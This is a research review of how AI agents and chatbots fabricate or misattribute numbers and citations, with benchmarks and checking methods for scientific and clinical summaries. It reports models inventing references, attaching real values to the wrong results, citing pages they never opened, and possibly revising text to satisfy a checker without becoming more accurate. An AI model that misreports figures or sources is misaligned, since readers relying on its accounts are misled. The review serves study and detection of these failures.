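A number that contradicts the evidence may be invented, or it may come from the wrong experiment. To find out which was more common, Alfaqeeh and colleagues labeled 256 numerical claims from 18 papers by hand. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors, not results. The agents' files supported 158 of the other 211. Of the 53 unsupported claims, 47 used a value that appeared in the files for something else, and six used a value that the annotators couldn't find.

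Wrong sources account for 89% of the unsupported claims in the sample. The researchers had oversampled claims that their automatic checker accepted, and weighting the sample to represent all the claims in these papers lowered the share to 81%.

| What the paper reported | What the matching value was |
|---|---|
| An error of 0.045 for the proposed method | A standard deviation, from a different run |
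| A fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The fidelity of the baseline method |
| A mean over three runs | The value from a single run |
| An error of 0.144 for a control condition | The error for a different condition |
| A multiplier of 1.57 for the number of quantum operations | A running time of 1.57 seconds |
| A result of 0.1000 | A configuration setting |

Some of these matches may be coincidences, because the agents' files contain so many numbers. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues changed the last digits of the claims, 88% of the altered values still appeared somewhere in the files. At that rate, 53 invented numbers would produce about 47 matches, which is how many the annotators found. The count alone is therefore weak evidence that the agents misplaced real numbers.

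The individual cases are more convincing. When a summary attaches a fidelity of 0.9992 to the wrong result, the number probably came from the baseline with that fidelity. But a multiplier of 1.57 is unlikely to have come from a running time of 1.57 seconds and may well be invented. Alfaqeeh and colleagues report only a few matches with such unrelated lines, so misattribution was probably the more common error, though its true share could be lower than 81%.

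The six values without a source are not necessarily fabricated either. Some came from earlier literature, and an agent may have computed others while writing and not saved them.

### Tracing a number to the run that produced it

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also built a checker to trace a number's source. It is an ordinary program that doesn't use a language model, and it works in five steps.

1. The program collects numbers with a decimal point, percent sign or exponent and at least two significant digits. It also collects the words around each number, or the row label, column header and caption if the number is in a table. It skips integers, and with them most sample sizes.

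2. It searches the agent's result files for matching values. A value u in the files matches a number v with d decimal places if it rounds to v, which means that |u − v| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ. For percentages it also tries 100u, so that 8.04% matches 0.0804.

3. It scores how well the context of each match fits. If C is the set of words around the number in the paper and E is the set of words in the label and file name of the match, the score is

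   s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|).

For example, if C has nine words, E has four and they share three, the score is 3/(√10 × √9) ≈ 0.32. The program ignores matches in bulk data, such as very long lists of numbers, and keeps the highest remaining score, S.

4. It repeats the search and scoring with ten false values, called decoys, which are v + k × 10⁻ᵈ for k = ±2, ±4, ±6, ±8 and ±10. It then computes

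   p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least S) / 11.

If no decoy scores as high as the real number, p is 1/11, or about 0.09. If one does, p rises to 0.18.

5. It certifies the number if S is at least 0.12 and p is at most 0.1. If it found no usable match, it labels the number "untraced". All other numbers are "unattributed".

One paper reported that a measure of entropy rose to 0.8749 bits. Two values in the files matched this number. The better match was 0.87487, labeled "half_chain_entropy_bits", with a score of 0.38. No decoy scored as high, and the program certified the number.

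Another paper reported a result of 0.1000 for an encoder that worked on raw sensor data. The value matched 24 entries, but the best match, a configuration setting, scored 0.11, just under the threshold, so the checker left the number unattributed. The annotators agreed with the checker in both cases. They traced the first number to its source and labeled the second as coming from the wrong source.

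For comparison, Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave each claim to Claude Opus 5.5, with the same instructions and three best matches that the annotators saw. The table below covers all 211 labeled results.

| Method | Supported claims accepted, of 158 | Unsupported claims accepted, of 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the value alone | 158 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 150 | 19 |
| Checker | 78 | 7 |

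Searching for the value alone is almost useless here because it accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported claims, depending on the sample. Claude recognized nearly all the supported claims but also accepted 19 unsupported ones, all with numbers from the wrong source. The checker accepted fewer claims of both kinds, and 78 of the 85 it accepted were supported (92%, exact 95% interval 84% to 97%). Claude and the checker work well together. On claims that the researchers had not used to tune any method, 51 of the 52 that both accepted were supported.

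The context score and the decoys protect against different errors. The context score catches misattributed numbers, and adding it raised the supported share of accepted claims from 77% to 92%. The decoys did not raise this share, but with them the program certified only 1.3% of deliberately false values, down from 18.9%. So they would matter more if an agent invented many of its numbers.

A number that the checker doesn't certify may still be correct. The annotators found support for 80 of the 126 claims that it left uncertified. When the sample is weighted to represent all claims, the checker certifies only about a third of the supported ones. It often fails on sentences that report several numbers, because most of the words around each number describe other results. In other cases, an unrelated entry shares more words with the claim than the true source does.

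Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran the checker on 99 of the benchmark's papers, which contained 14,577 eligible numbers. It certified an average of 76% of the numbers per paper for GPT-6 Astra and 63% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 8% to 17% for the other seven agents. The Astra figure comes from just four papers.

The low result for Claude Opus 5.5 (14%) is surprising, because the benchmark's judge had rated its integrity almost as highly as GPT-5.6 Sol's. The judge applied only two or three criteria about where the numbers came from to each paper. Claude may have reported its headline results correctly and the rest less carefully, but Alfaqeeh and colleagues consider this a hypothesis that needs more labeled claims to test.

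### What carries over to summaries of published papers

The 81% figure doesn't carry over to summaries. An agent's files can contain many thousands of numbers, while a published paper may have a few hundred, so an invented number is much less likely to match one in the paper by chance. Searching the paper for each value should therefore catch more invented numbers than searching the agents' files did, but it wouldn't catch real values taken from the wrong row.

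Studies of published papers differ on whether misattributed or invented numbers are more common. In the first session of the sepsis test by Oami and colleagues, 17 outcome entries were incorrect, a category that includes misattributed numbers, and five were fabricated. Helms Andersen and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with invented values in five of seven confabulations. An older study, *Automatically Extracting Numerical Results from Randomized Controlled Trials with Large Language Models* (2024), reports that both errors were common in the outputs of GPT-4 and other models.

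Omissions are often more common than fabricated numbers or real numbers attached to the wrong result. In *What level of automation is "good enough"?*, a comparison of models for meta-analysis, missing fields made up 87.8% of all errors and incorrect values 10.3%. The incorrect values included mix-ups between groups, such as giving the share of men in the whole study (10%) instead of the share in the treatment group (5%).

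*Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* reports similar results for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on orthopedic papers. Most problems were missing details, but in the sections on surgery, errors often came from assigning a technique to the wrong operation, such as a patient's first surgery instead of a later repair. None of these studies counts misattributed numbers separately, so their share in summaries of published papers is unknown.

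The checker's method could also work on published papers, because a table's row labels, column headers and caption describe its values much as the labels in a result file do. But the checker matches exact words, which suits an agent that uses the same terms in its files and its paper. A summary for patients may say "heart attack" where the table says "myocardial infarction", and exact matching would not connect the two.

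The summary of the imaginary trial shows two more weaknesses in the checker. The checker could certify the risk ratio of 0.60, and it would label the invented confidence limits, 0.42 and 0.86, as untraced. But it would also label the two correct percentages as untraced, because they are derived numbers. It would also skip the integers 240 and 30, so it would not check the summary's one misattributed number.

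## Invented references in experiments with language models

A reference is easier to check than a number, because a checker can search for the title in databases such as PubMed and Google Scholar to see whether the work exists. Software can do most of the searching, so one experiment from 2026 covered more than 330,000 references. Invented references are therefore the best-measured kind of fabrication, and people often use their rate to judge how far to trust a model's numbers.

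### Three kinds of citation error

Suppose a language model cites the imaginary heart attack trial. The citation can go wrong in three ways:

- The work does not exist. The model has made up a title, often with real researchers as authors and a real journal.
- The work exists, but a detail such as the year, volume or page is wrong.
- The work exists and every detail is right, but it doesn't support the claim. A summary might cite the trial as proof that the treatment prevents heart attacks, although its result was inconclusive.

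References, like numbers, can be fabricated, altered or misattributed. Only fabricated references count as invented, but many published rates combine them with altered ones. The two can also be hard to tell apart, because a reference with a garbled title may be an invention or a bad copy of a real one.

### References from memory

Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics typical of first-year college papers. They searched for all 636 references and counted a work as real if they found a match or near match for its title and authors. They found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's did not exist. For book chapters, the figure was 70% for both models.

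Language models invent references less often on familiar topics. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, had GPT-4o write six reviews on three mental disorders. It invented 35 of 176 references (19.9%). The rate was 6% for major depression, which has a very large literature, compared with 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder.

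Both studies also checked the details of the works that did exist. The table below shows how often each detail was wrong.

| Detail | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 6% | 3% | 16% |
| Authors | 14% | 6% | 15% |
| Year | 22% | 16% | 23% |
| Volume, issue or pages | 34% | 13% | 28–30% for each |

All three models got numbers wrong more often than titles or authors. The words of a title help predict one another, but nothing about an article determines its page numbers, so a model that hasn't memorized them has to guess. The columns don't show that GPT-4o was worse than GPT-4, because GPT-4o wrote about narrower topics and had to supply at least 20 references per review instead of five.

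More recently, *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* (Seifi and Seyfi, 2026) used the same approach for neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and similar conditions. On March 10, 2026, Seifi and Seyfi asked each of three models for ten recent references on each of ten topics, with web search off and instructions not to invent anything. Two specialists then looked up all 300 references without knowing which model had produced them. They found that 85 (28.3%) did not exist and that 165 (55.0%), including those 85, had some inaccuracy.

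| Model | Does not exist | Major error | Minor error | Fully accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8% | 2% | 13% | 77% |
| GPT-5.3 | 27% | 17% | 25% | 31% |
| Grok-4 | 50% | 16% | 7% | 27% |

A wrong title, author, journal or year was a major error, and a slip such as a wrong page number was a minor one. GPT-5.3 and Grok-4 had similar results when every inaccuracy was counted (69% and 73%), but Grok-4 invented nearly twice as many references.

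Even the difference between Grok-4 and GPT-5.3 is uncertain, because references in the same answer tend to be right or wrong together, and each model was asked about each topic only once. Grok-4 invented none of its ten references on dangerously high pressure inside the skull, but nine of ten on brain monitoring. Once Seifi and Seyfi accounted for this clustering, the difference between the two models was no longer statistically significant. Newer models have since replaced all three.

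A working link doesn't show that a reference is real. Linardon and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave 33 of its 35 invented references a DOI, the permanent identifier that leads to an article online, and that 21 of these DOIs led to real articles on other subjects. In the neurocritical care test, 54% of the invented references had no identifier, compared with 26% of the others, so a missing identifier is a weak warning sign. A reader has to compare the title on the linked page with the title in the reference.

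### Topic, date and prompt

Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ran the largest experiment and found the widest range of rates. In *GhostCite*, they asked 13 models for references in 40 fields of computer science and checked 331,809 of them. About half (50.3%) had no match. The share without a match ranged from 14.23% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 94.93% for Hunyuan-A13B, from the Chinese company Tencent. It was 21.84% for Claude Sonnet 4, 50.92% for GPT-5 and 79.98% for Grok 4 Fast. The DeepSeek, OpenAI and Grok models ranked in the same order as in the neurocritical care test, although the subject and the model versions were different.

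The prompt probably raised all these rates. It required exactly 10, 20 or 30 references and ruled out an empty list, so a model that could recall only six had to invent the rest or return too few. People who ask for help with a paragraph rarely insist on a set number of references. Xu and colleagues describe their rates as a controlled baseline, not an estimate of how often models invent references in ordinary use.

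The rate of invented references varied almost as much by subject as by model. Averaged over the 13 models, it was 28.8% for research on language processing and 80.2% for research on digital libraries. It also rose with the date on the reference, from 27.61% for works dated 2000 to 98.75% for those dated 2025. A model's training data contains no papers published after the data ends, and few mentions of those published shortly before.

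In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) directly tested the effect of dates. He asked ten models, most of them small or mid-sized, for papers on about 100 topics, using one prompt for the most important and influential papers and another for the most significant advances from 2020 to 2025. The share of references without a confirmed match was 55.0% for the influential papers and 74.1% for the recent ones, and all ten models did worse on the recent ones. The rate also differed by field, at 26.6% in language processing and AI and 50.1% in structural engineering.

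Naser also reports that none of 3,030 responses in a control condition contained an invented reference. The control prompt told the models not to cite anything, so the result shows only that they followed this instruction. It doesn't support Naser's conclusion that models invent references only when someone asks for them.

### How the scoring changes the rate

Naser's results show how much a rate depends on the rule for a match. The software looked up each reference in three databases and scored the best match from 0 to 100:

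score = 60T + 20A + 20Y.

T is the number of words the two titles share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. A and Y measure how well the authors and the year match, each on a scale from 0 to 1. In the main analysis, every reference that scored below 80 counted as a hallucination.

Suppose a model gets the authors and year right but replaces two words of an eight-word title. The two titles share six of their ten distinct words, so the score is 36 + 20 + 20 = 76, and the reference counts as a hallucination even though a reader could easily find the paper. With a threshold of 65, it would count as real.

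| Model | Rate with a threshold of 80 | Rate with a threshold of 65 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |
| All ten models | 41.7% | 17.4% |

The lower rates are closer to the share of references that don't exist. When another model searched the web for a sample of the references, it found 71 of the 75 that had scored between 65 and 79, but only eight of the 75 that had scored lower. Most of the references that the stricter rule counts as hallucinations are therefore real works with wrong details. Newer models didn't always do better. Under both rules, GPT-5-mini did better than the older GPT-4o-mini, but Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than Haiku 3.5.

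In another respect, the rates in the table are too low. The rate for all ten models, 41.7%, is below both the 55.0% for influential papers and the 74.1% for recent ones, which would be impossible if it covered only those two prompts. The totals probably include a separate and much easier task, in which models chose papers from a list that Naser supplied instead of recalling them.

Xu and colleagues used a simpler rule. They passed a reference if its title was at least 90% the same, letter by letter, as the title of a real work, regardless of the authors, year and journal. This rule misses references that combine a real title with made-up authors, but it wrongly flags few real references. When the researchers checked 400 flagged references by hand, they agreed with the software on 392. Most of the other eight were not papers or were hard to find in databases.

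Models were poor at judging whether a reference was real. Xu and colleagues gave each of the 13 models 100 references that they had already classified, half as valid and half as invalid. The models were right only 38% of the time on average, below the 50% expected from random guessing, and they rejected 70% of the valid references. The wording of the question may partly explain this. It asked whether the title, authors, year and venue were all accurate, so a cautious model could reject a real work over a small discrepancy.

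Repeating the request is more informative, because a model tends to recall the same real papers each time but invents different ones. In Naser's test, only 16.5% of the titles produced by just one model had a match, against 95.6% of those produced by at least three. If these figures include choices from the supplied list, they overstate the benefit, since several models would often pick the same listed paper. But Xu and colleagues, who used no such list, also found that valid references recurred much more often than invalid ones.

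### What search changes

A model with a search tool can copy a title from a search result instead of recalling it. In July 2026, Liu, Jin and colleagues tested three chatbots with web search turned on (*Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*). They took 20 questions from new reviews by Cochrane, an organization that publishes systematic reviews of medical treatments. For each question, they asked each chatbot for individual studies four times as a patient, four times as a clinician and four times as a researcher, which produced 720 answers.

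| Model | References matched to a real study | Matched references with wrong details | References with no real work behind them | Share of the Cochrane review's studies found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2,956 | 175 (5.9%) | 23 | 37.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,792 | 55 (1.5%) | 0 | 63.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 928 | 2 (0.2%) | 0 | 17.3% |

The percentages 5.9%, 1.5% and 0.2% refer to real studies cited with a wrong author, year, journal or page. Invented references were much rarer. Even for Claude, Liu and colleagues failed to trace only 23 of 2,979 references (about 0.8%). Gemini's nearly perfect record is based on few references, because it named about four studies per answer, compared with 16 for GPT-5.5.

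The difference from the 28.3% in neurocritical care is large, although the two tests used different models and questions. Search is the most likely reason for most of the difference. Newer models may also be better at recalling references, and Liu and colleagues' prompt did not require a fixed number of them.

When Xu and colleagues switched on web search and step-by-step reasoning together, the average rate of invalid references rose slightly, from 52.65% to 54.78%, and GPT-5's rose from 42.54% to 58.97%. This is weak evidence about chatbots that do search, because the researchers reached the models through an outside service whose settings may not have activated the developers' own search tools.

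Some systems are built around retrieval. *Now in Nature* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, announced that *Nature* had accepted a paper on OpenScholar, the institute's open-source system that answers questions about scientific literature with citations readers can verify. If a system like this takes every reference from the record of a paper it has retrieved, it has little opportunity to invent one, but it can still cite a paper that doesn't support the sentence it is attached to.

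*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* reports that general tools with search still fabricated between 3% and 13% of the web addresses they cited. This is consistent with the low rates in Liu and colleagues' test, which counted works rather than addresses, because a model can name a real paper but make up the link to it.

### Whether the source supports the claim

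As invented references become rarer, the third kind of error matters more. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models as research agents that search the web and write reports with citations. Their links generally worked and led to relevant pages, but every provider scored lowest on whether the pages supported the claims, and those scores fell when the agents searched more. Agents that search more may find more pages to cite without reading each one more carefully. In the test by Singha Roy and colleagues, two models never opened most of the documents they cited.

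The share of citations that support the claims they are attached to varies as widely as the share that are invented. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark of 100 PhD-level research tasks. The cited page supported the claim for 78% of citations by OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% of those by Claude with search. In another benchmark, based on questions from users of the search service Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

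Such scores can also be too high if the checker skips links that don't work. Suppose 13% of a report's links don't work, and 94% of the remaining citations support their claims. The score would be 94%, but only 0.87 × 0.94, or about 82%, of all the citations support their claims.

None of these tests gives a separate rate for numerical claims. The closest evidence is the lymphoma guideline test by Knauer and colleagues, in which 13% of the trial results in one draft and 38% in the other were wrong. A citation to a real trial is therefore weak evidence that the hazard ratio next to it is correct. Checking that the trial exists would have caught these errors only if the trial itself was invented.

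### From invented references to invented numbers

No one seems to have measured invented references and invented numbers in the same models with the same papers. Separate studies suggest that how often a model invents references is a poor predictor of how often it invents numbers when it has been given the paper.

GPT-4o invented 19.9% of its references in the test on mental disorders, but an earlier version fabricated only about 1% of the outcome entries in the sepsis test by Oami and colleagues. Xu and colleagues found no match for 59.47% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's references, whereas the model had no hallucinations in 75 answers about papers it could read. Both models had to recall the references but could look up the facts in the text.

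A model can cite studies almost perfectly and still mix up the numbers inside one. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the fewest errors in Liu and colleagues' test, but it swapped the survival times of two treatments in the cancer trial that Ren and colleagues examined. Copying a title from a search result doesn't test whether a model can match a value to the right treatment group.

Invented references are more relevant to fabricated numbers when the number is missing from the model's text. A model that summarizes a paper from its title alone, or gives a confidence interval the paper never printed, makes the same kind of guess as when it writes a reference from memory. The frequent errors in years and page numbers suggest that models recall numbers less reliably than names and titles. A model that invents many references may therefore also be likely to invent a missing sample size.

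GLM 4.5, which appears in two of the large tests, fits this idea. It had the second-lowest rate of invalid references among Xu and colleagues' 13 models and the lowest fabrication rate in Roig's test of unanswerable questions. But the rates were far apart, at 21.25% for references and 1.19% at best for the questions. Even if the two tendencies go together, a model's rate of invented references can't be used to estimate its rate of invented numbers.

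## Checking a summary's numbers against the paper

A reader can check a reference by looking up its title, but to check a number, a reader or a program has to open the paper, find the value and make sure that it measures what the summary claims. Alfaqeeh and colleagues distinguish checks against a source from consistency checks, which don't require the paper because they only test whether the reported numbers fit together.

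### Four steps and how they fail

An automatic checker typically splits the summary into claims, finds the relevant passage or table cell for each one, compares the two, and flags the claim if they don't appear to match.

Splitting a sentence into separate claims can remove a number's context. In the summary of the imaginary heart attack trial, "15% had an event under treatment, against 25% under control" contains two claims. If a program cuts the sentence at the comma, the second claim becomes "against 25% under control", which no longer mentions an event.

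The search can miss the right passage, so a number it doesn't find isn't necessarily invented. If the checker reads the same badly converted text as the model that wrote the summary, it will confirm a value that the conversion moved into the wrong column.

The comparison has to allow for rounding and for numbers calculated from others in the paper, such as the trial's total of 240 participants. But the more rounding and arithmetic a checker allows, the more wrong numbers it will accept.

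Finally, the checker needs a rule for what counts as an error, and a strict rule produces false alarms. *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* adds a second check to reduce them. GPT-5.4 labels the claims, and a coding agent then rechecks those labeled contradictory against the original paper's tables, figures and source files. The agent can clear correct claims that were wrongly flagged, but it doesn't recheck errors that GPT-5.4 missed.

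If each of the four steps works for 95% of claims, independently of the others, all four work for only about 81% of claims (0.95⁴).

### Matching numbers

The Quantity Hallucination Index, one of the three parts of the summary measure by Katwe and colleagues, compares numbers without using a language model as a judge. Software first collects the numbers in each text and pairs each one with a context anchor, the noun phrase or name it belongs to. For example, the anchor of "$4.2 billion" might be "acquisition price". The software then looks for a match in four ways:

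- an exact match, which ignores formatting, so that 2,500 equals 2.5K
- a match within 5%, to allow for rounding
- a derived match, in which arithmetic on the source's values gives the number
- a match between dates written in different ways.

In the summary of the trial, 0.60 and 30 match exactly, and 240, 15% and 25% are derived matches. The invented confidence limits, 0.42 and 0.86, aren't within 5% of any value in the paper, so the method catches them, but it misses the misattributed 30. The anchor could reveal this error, because the paper links the 30 events to the control group. But Katwe and colleagues use anchors only to choose between several numerical matches, and the paper has only one 30.

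The looser matches can also accept invented numbers. Katwe and colleagues illustrate derived matches with a sum, but the two percentages in the example require division. If a checker also allows subtraction, it will accept the invented lower limit, because 1.02 − 0.60 = 0.42. The 5% tolerance would accept an upper limit of 0.98 instead of 1.02, which would make the inconclusive trial look statistically significant.

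To turn the matches into a score, the index also needs a reference summary, usually one written by a person. Suppose the reference gives the seven correct values: 240, 15%, 25%, 18, 0.60, 0.35 and 1.02. Call the source I, the reference R and the generated summary G, and let n(IG) be the number of values that I and G share. The index is

QHI = (e^E + e^P) / (e^E + e^P + e^O + e^N + e^L),

with the terms defined in the table. The example counts the paper's seven printed values, including both group sizes, and allows derived matches only for the total and the two percentages.

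| Term | Formula | Summary with errors | Correct summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| E: values in all three texts | 3n(IRG) / (n(I) + n(R) + n(G)) | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| P: values in both summaries | 2n(RG) / (n(R) + n(G)) | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| O: values in the source and the generated summary | 2n(IG) / (n(I) + n(G)) | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| N: generated values found in neither other text | (n(G) − n(RG) − n(IG) + n(IRG)) / n(G) | 0.29 | 0.00 |
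| L: intended to measure omissions | (n(R) − n(IR) + n(IRG)) / (n(R) + n(G)) | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| QHI | | 0.43 | 0.50 |

A perfect summary scores only 0.50, and one with three wrong numbers out of seven still scores 0.43. The difference is small because two of the penalties grow as the summary improves. O counts every value shared with the source, even if the reference has it too. L should rise when the summary omits something, but here it rises when the summary includes a correct value. The formula's maximum is 2e/(2e + 3), or about 0.64, yet one of the paper's examples has a score of 0.95.

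The validation is also weak. Katwe and colleagues compared the index with human ratings of 16 systems' summaries of 100 news articles. The rank correlation was 0.39 for the systems' average scores and 0.08 for individual summaries. The paper describes these correlations in one place as agreement with ratings of quantities and in another as agreement with more general ratings, so it is unclear how well the index tracks errors in numbers. Most of the summaries also had the highest possible rating for consistency with the source, so there were few errors to detect.

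For someone checking a single summary, the list of unmatched numbers is more useful than the score, and it doesn't require a reference summary.

### Entailment models and numbers

An entailment model compares whole statements, so it could in principle detect that a summary has assigned 30 events to the wrong group. In the test by Katwe and colleagues, the entailment checker MiniCheck had a correlation of 0.38 with the ratings of individual summaries, far above the 0.08 for the number index. But another entailment measure, AlignScore, had a correlation of −0.12 on sentences containing numbers.

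Entailment models can miss a wrong number partly because the sentence containing it can look almost identical to the right one. "The 95% confidence interval was 0.42 to 0.86" differs from the correct sentence only in two numbers. *EQUATE* (2019), an early test of how entailment models handle quantities, describes the models of the time as treating the task like a matching problem. *TRUE* (2022) found that even the best measures missed subtle inconsistencies, and that a model may fail to report a contradiction if only a small part of the text is wrong. Papers are also long, and *TRUE* warns that such models may struggle with long inputs.

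The opposite error occurs when a summary expresses the same quantity differently. *FZI-WIM at SemEval-2024 Task 2* (2024) describes a system that used a language model to judge statements about clinical trial records. In the sections on interventions, adverse events and results, most of its errors involved numerical reasoning. Of 224 statements that reworded a quantity without changing its meaning, the system got 34 wrong after judging the original versions correctly. These errors involved converting fractions to percentages, months to weeks or one unit to another.

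Tables are a further problem because these models were trained to compare sentences. A program must first turn a cell such as "0.60" into a sentence by adding the row label, the column header and often the caption. If it picks the wrong header, the model compares the claim with a false statement.

### Language models as judges

A general-purpose language model can read a claim and its source, give a verdict and explain it. In *Factored Verification* (2023), George and Stuhlmüller of Elicit used this approach for summaries of research papers. A model splits the summary into claims, and GPT-4 then estimates the probability that the source supports each one. The probability that the whole summary is correct is the product

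P(summary) = P(claim 1) × P(claim 2) × … × P(claim n).

Multiplying the claims' probabilities of being right assumes that errors are independent, and it penalizes long summaries. If each of 20 claims has a 97% chance of being right, the product is only 54%.

GPT-3.5 correctly classified 71.2% of the summaries in a standard test when it checked each claim separately, compared with 63.3% when it listed and checked all the claims in response to a single prompt. GPT-4 reached 76.2% with separate checks.

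George and Stuhlmüller then applied a simplified version to summaries that each answered a question from eight abstracts. They checked about a hundred of GPT-4's verdicts by hand and agreed every time it had accepted a claim, but only 66% of the time when it had rejected one, so they multiplied the reported number of hallucinations by two thirds.

| Model | Reported per summary | Adjusted | Adjusted, after revision |
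|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4 | 1.26 | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| Claude 2 | 2.32 | 1.55 | 0.95 |

These rates are out of date, since developers have replaced all three models several times. They also cover every kind of unsupported claim, such as crediting a finding to two abstracts when only one reported it. The last column shows the rates after the models revised their summaries using the checker's criticisms. The same method counted the remaining errors, so some of the improvement may come from revisions that satisfied the checker without making the summaries more accurate.

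More recent evidence on LLM judges is mixed. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, concludes that they are unreliable at finding hallucinations in summaries of clinical documents.

A checker can also be right about most of the statements it accepts and still miss many errors. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) tested a system that checks summaries of health records one statement at a time, with rules for numbers, dates and negation. Of the statements it accepted, 89% had support in the records, but so did 75% of all 3,786 statements. The published figures imply that 944 statements were unsupported and that the system accepted 288 of them, or 31%.

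### How well detectors do on scientific text

For *SciHallu* (2025), Hossain, Ray Choudhury and Alhoori used GPT-4o mini to alter paragraphs from papers published between 2018 and 2021. Some alterations changed only words or phrases, while others changed a sentence or the whole paragraph. The researchers then used six small open-weight models to classify whether each paragraph contained a hallucination.

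Phi-4, the best of the six models, was right 82% of the time about whether a paragraph had been altered. About 73% of the paragraphs had been, so always answering yes would have scored 73%. Four of the models scored lower than that. The best of those four, which scored 70%, flagged 95% of the paragraphs with the smallest alterations but also 93% of the unaltered ones. When the models had to name the size of the alteration, none labeled more than 2.4% of the word-level ones correctly. Changing a single number is a word-level alteration, but the results don't include a separate score for altered numbers.

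*Overview of the SciHal25 Shared Task on Hallucination Detection for Scientific Content* (Li, Palfi and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest based on answers from Scopus AI, a commercial research assistant. Programs had to decide whether the cited abstracts supported a claim, contradicted it or did neither. The best F1 score was 0.62, but it was 0.47 when programs had to choose from eight labels, including one for wrong numbers.

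The test was unusually hard because the organizers built it from claims that an expert and a language model had labeled differently. When a second expert labeled such claims, the two experts agreed on only 55% of them. They agreed more often on wrong numbers than on most other types of error. But numerical errors made up only 2.9% of the labels. That share doesn't show how common such errors are in real answers, because a language model had been used to insert errors into about two thirds of the claims.

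#### Altered numbers in claims

In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) changed the numbers in true claims and gave models the evidence needed to check them. The claims came from general fact-checking rather than research papers.

| Change to a true claim | GPT-5.4 Pro correct | Gemini 2.5 Flash correct |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 78% | 75% |
| Random number of the same length | 90% | 92% |
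| Wrong range | 93% | 92% |
| "About" and a wrong number | 93% | 92% |
| Wrong number in another form, such as "six percent" for "3.5%" | 86% | 86% |
| Inverted value | 39% | 54% |
| Number replaced by # symbols | 17% | 20% |

GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini each caught 74% of the altered claims on average. That figure understates their ability to spot a wrong number, because about a fifth of the altered claims had # symbols where the number should be. Without those claims, the averages are about 87% and 88%, respectively. But the models also rejected 22% and 25% of the true claims, so a reader would have to investigate many false alarms.

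Training on altered numbers raised accuracy to 98.7% for a model with only eight billion parameters. But the training has to include the kinds of errors the model needs to catch. A version trained on every type of change except # symbols caught 13% of claims with those symbols. The same model trained only on unaltered claims caught 9% of the altered ones.

#### Claims about tables and figures

The closest test to checking a paper's results is a November 2026 contest, which Ho, Wu and colleagues describe in *Overview of the NTCIR-19 SciClaimEval Task*. They took 1,633 examples from 180 papers in medicine, machine learning and language processing. Each example paired a sentence from a paper with a table or figure. For most sentences, annotators also made a second version of the table or figure that no longer supported the sentence, for instance by changing a cell or swapping two column names.

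The main measure, pair accuracy, counts a pair as correct only if a system accepts the claim with the original table or figure and rejects it with the altered one. Random guessing would score 25%. The two best systems scored 98.1%, but they compared both versions, which someone checking a summary can't do. The best system that judged each version on its own scored 73.8%. It got 86.5% of the individual judgments right, and at that rate two independent judgments would both be right about 75% of the time.

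On a separate set of examples, Claude Fable 5 scored 74.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 70.2% without the comparison, so about one claim in four still led to at least one mistake, either a missed error or a false alarm. Some of the claims contained no numbers, so the scores don't measure accuracy on numbers alone. Supplying tables as structured text instead of images didn't clearly improve results, perhaps because most teams had designed their systems for images. Both models were recent, but newer versions now exist.

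### Adding a second model

Two models can extract the same data independently, as pairs of systematic reviewers do. In a 2024 test, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus each extracted 391 items from 17 publications on prostate cancer trials. They gave the same answer for 342 items, and 94% of those answers were right. On the 49 items where they disagreed, GPT-4 Turbo was right 41% of the time and Claude 50%. After each model reviewed the other's answers, they agreed on 25 more items, and 76% of those answers were right.

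Comparing GPT-4 Turbo's answers with Claude's guarded against invented content better than against missing values. Among the first 342 answers on which the two models agreed, precision was 1.00 and recall 0.92, so nearly all the mistakes were values that both missed. Only 0.25% of the shared answers contained invented content, compared with 2.3% of all GPT-4 Turbo's answers and 2.8% of all Claude's.

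In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 separately list the numerical statements in a paper and record where each number appears. Ordinary code then checks the statements that both models found, while those found by only one model go into a separate list of unverified items.

Two models are less informative than two independent reviewers, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), Hossain, Yousefi and Lim found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. The effective number of independent judges is

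n / (1 + (n − 1)r) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5.

With the same correlation, two judges provide about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Models from the same developer may share more errors. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* warns that a GPT-based judge may give high scores to GPT-written text containing errors that both models fail to recognize.

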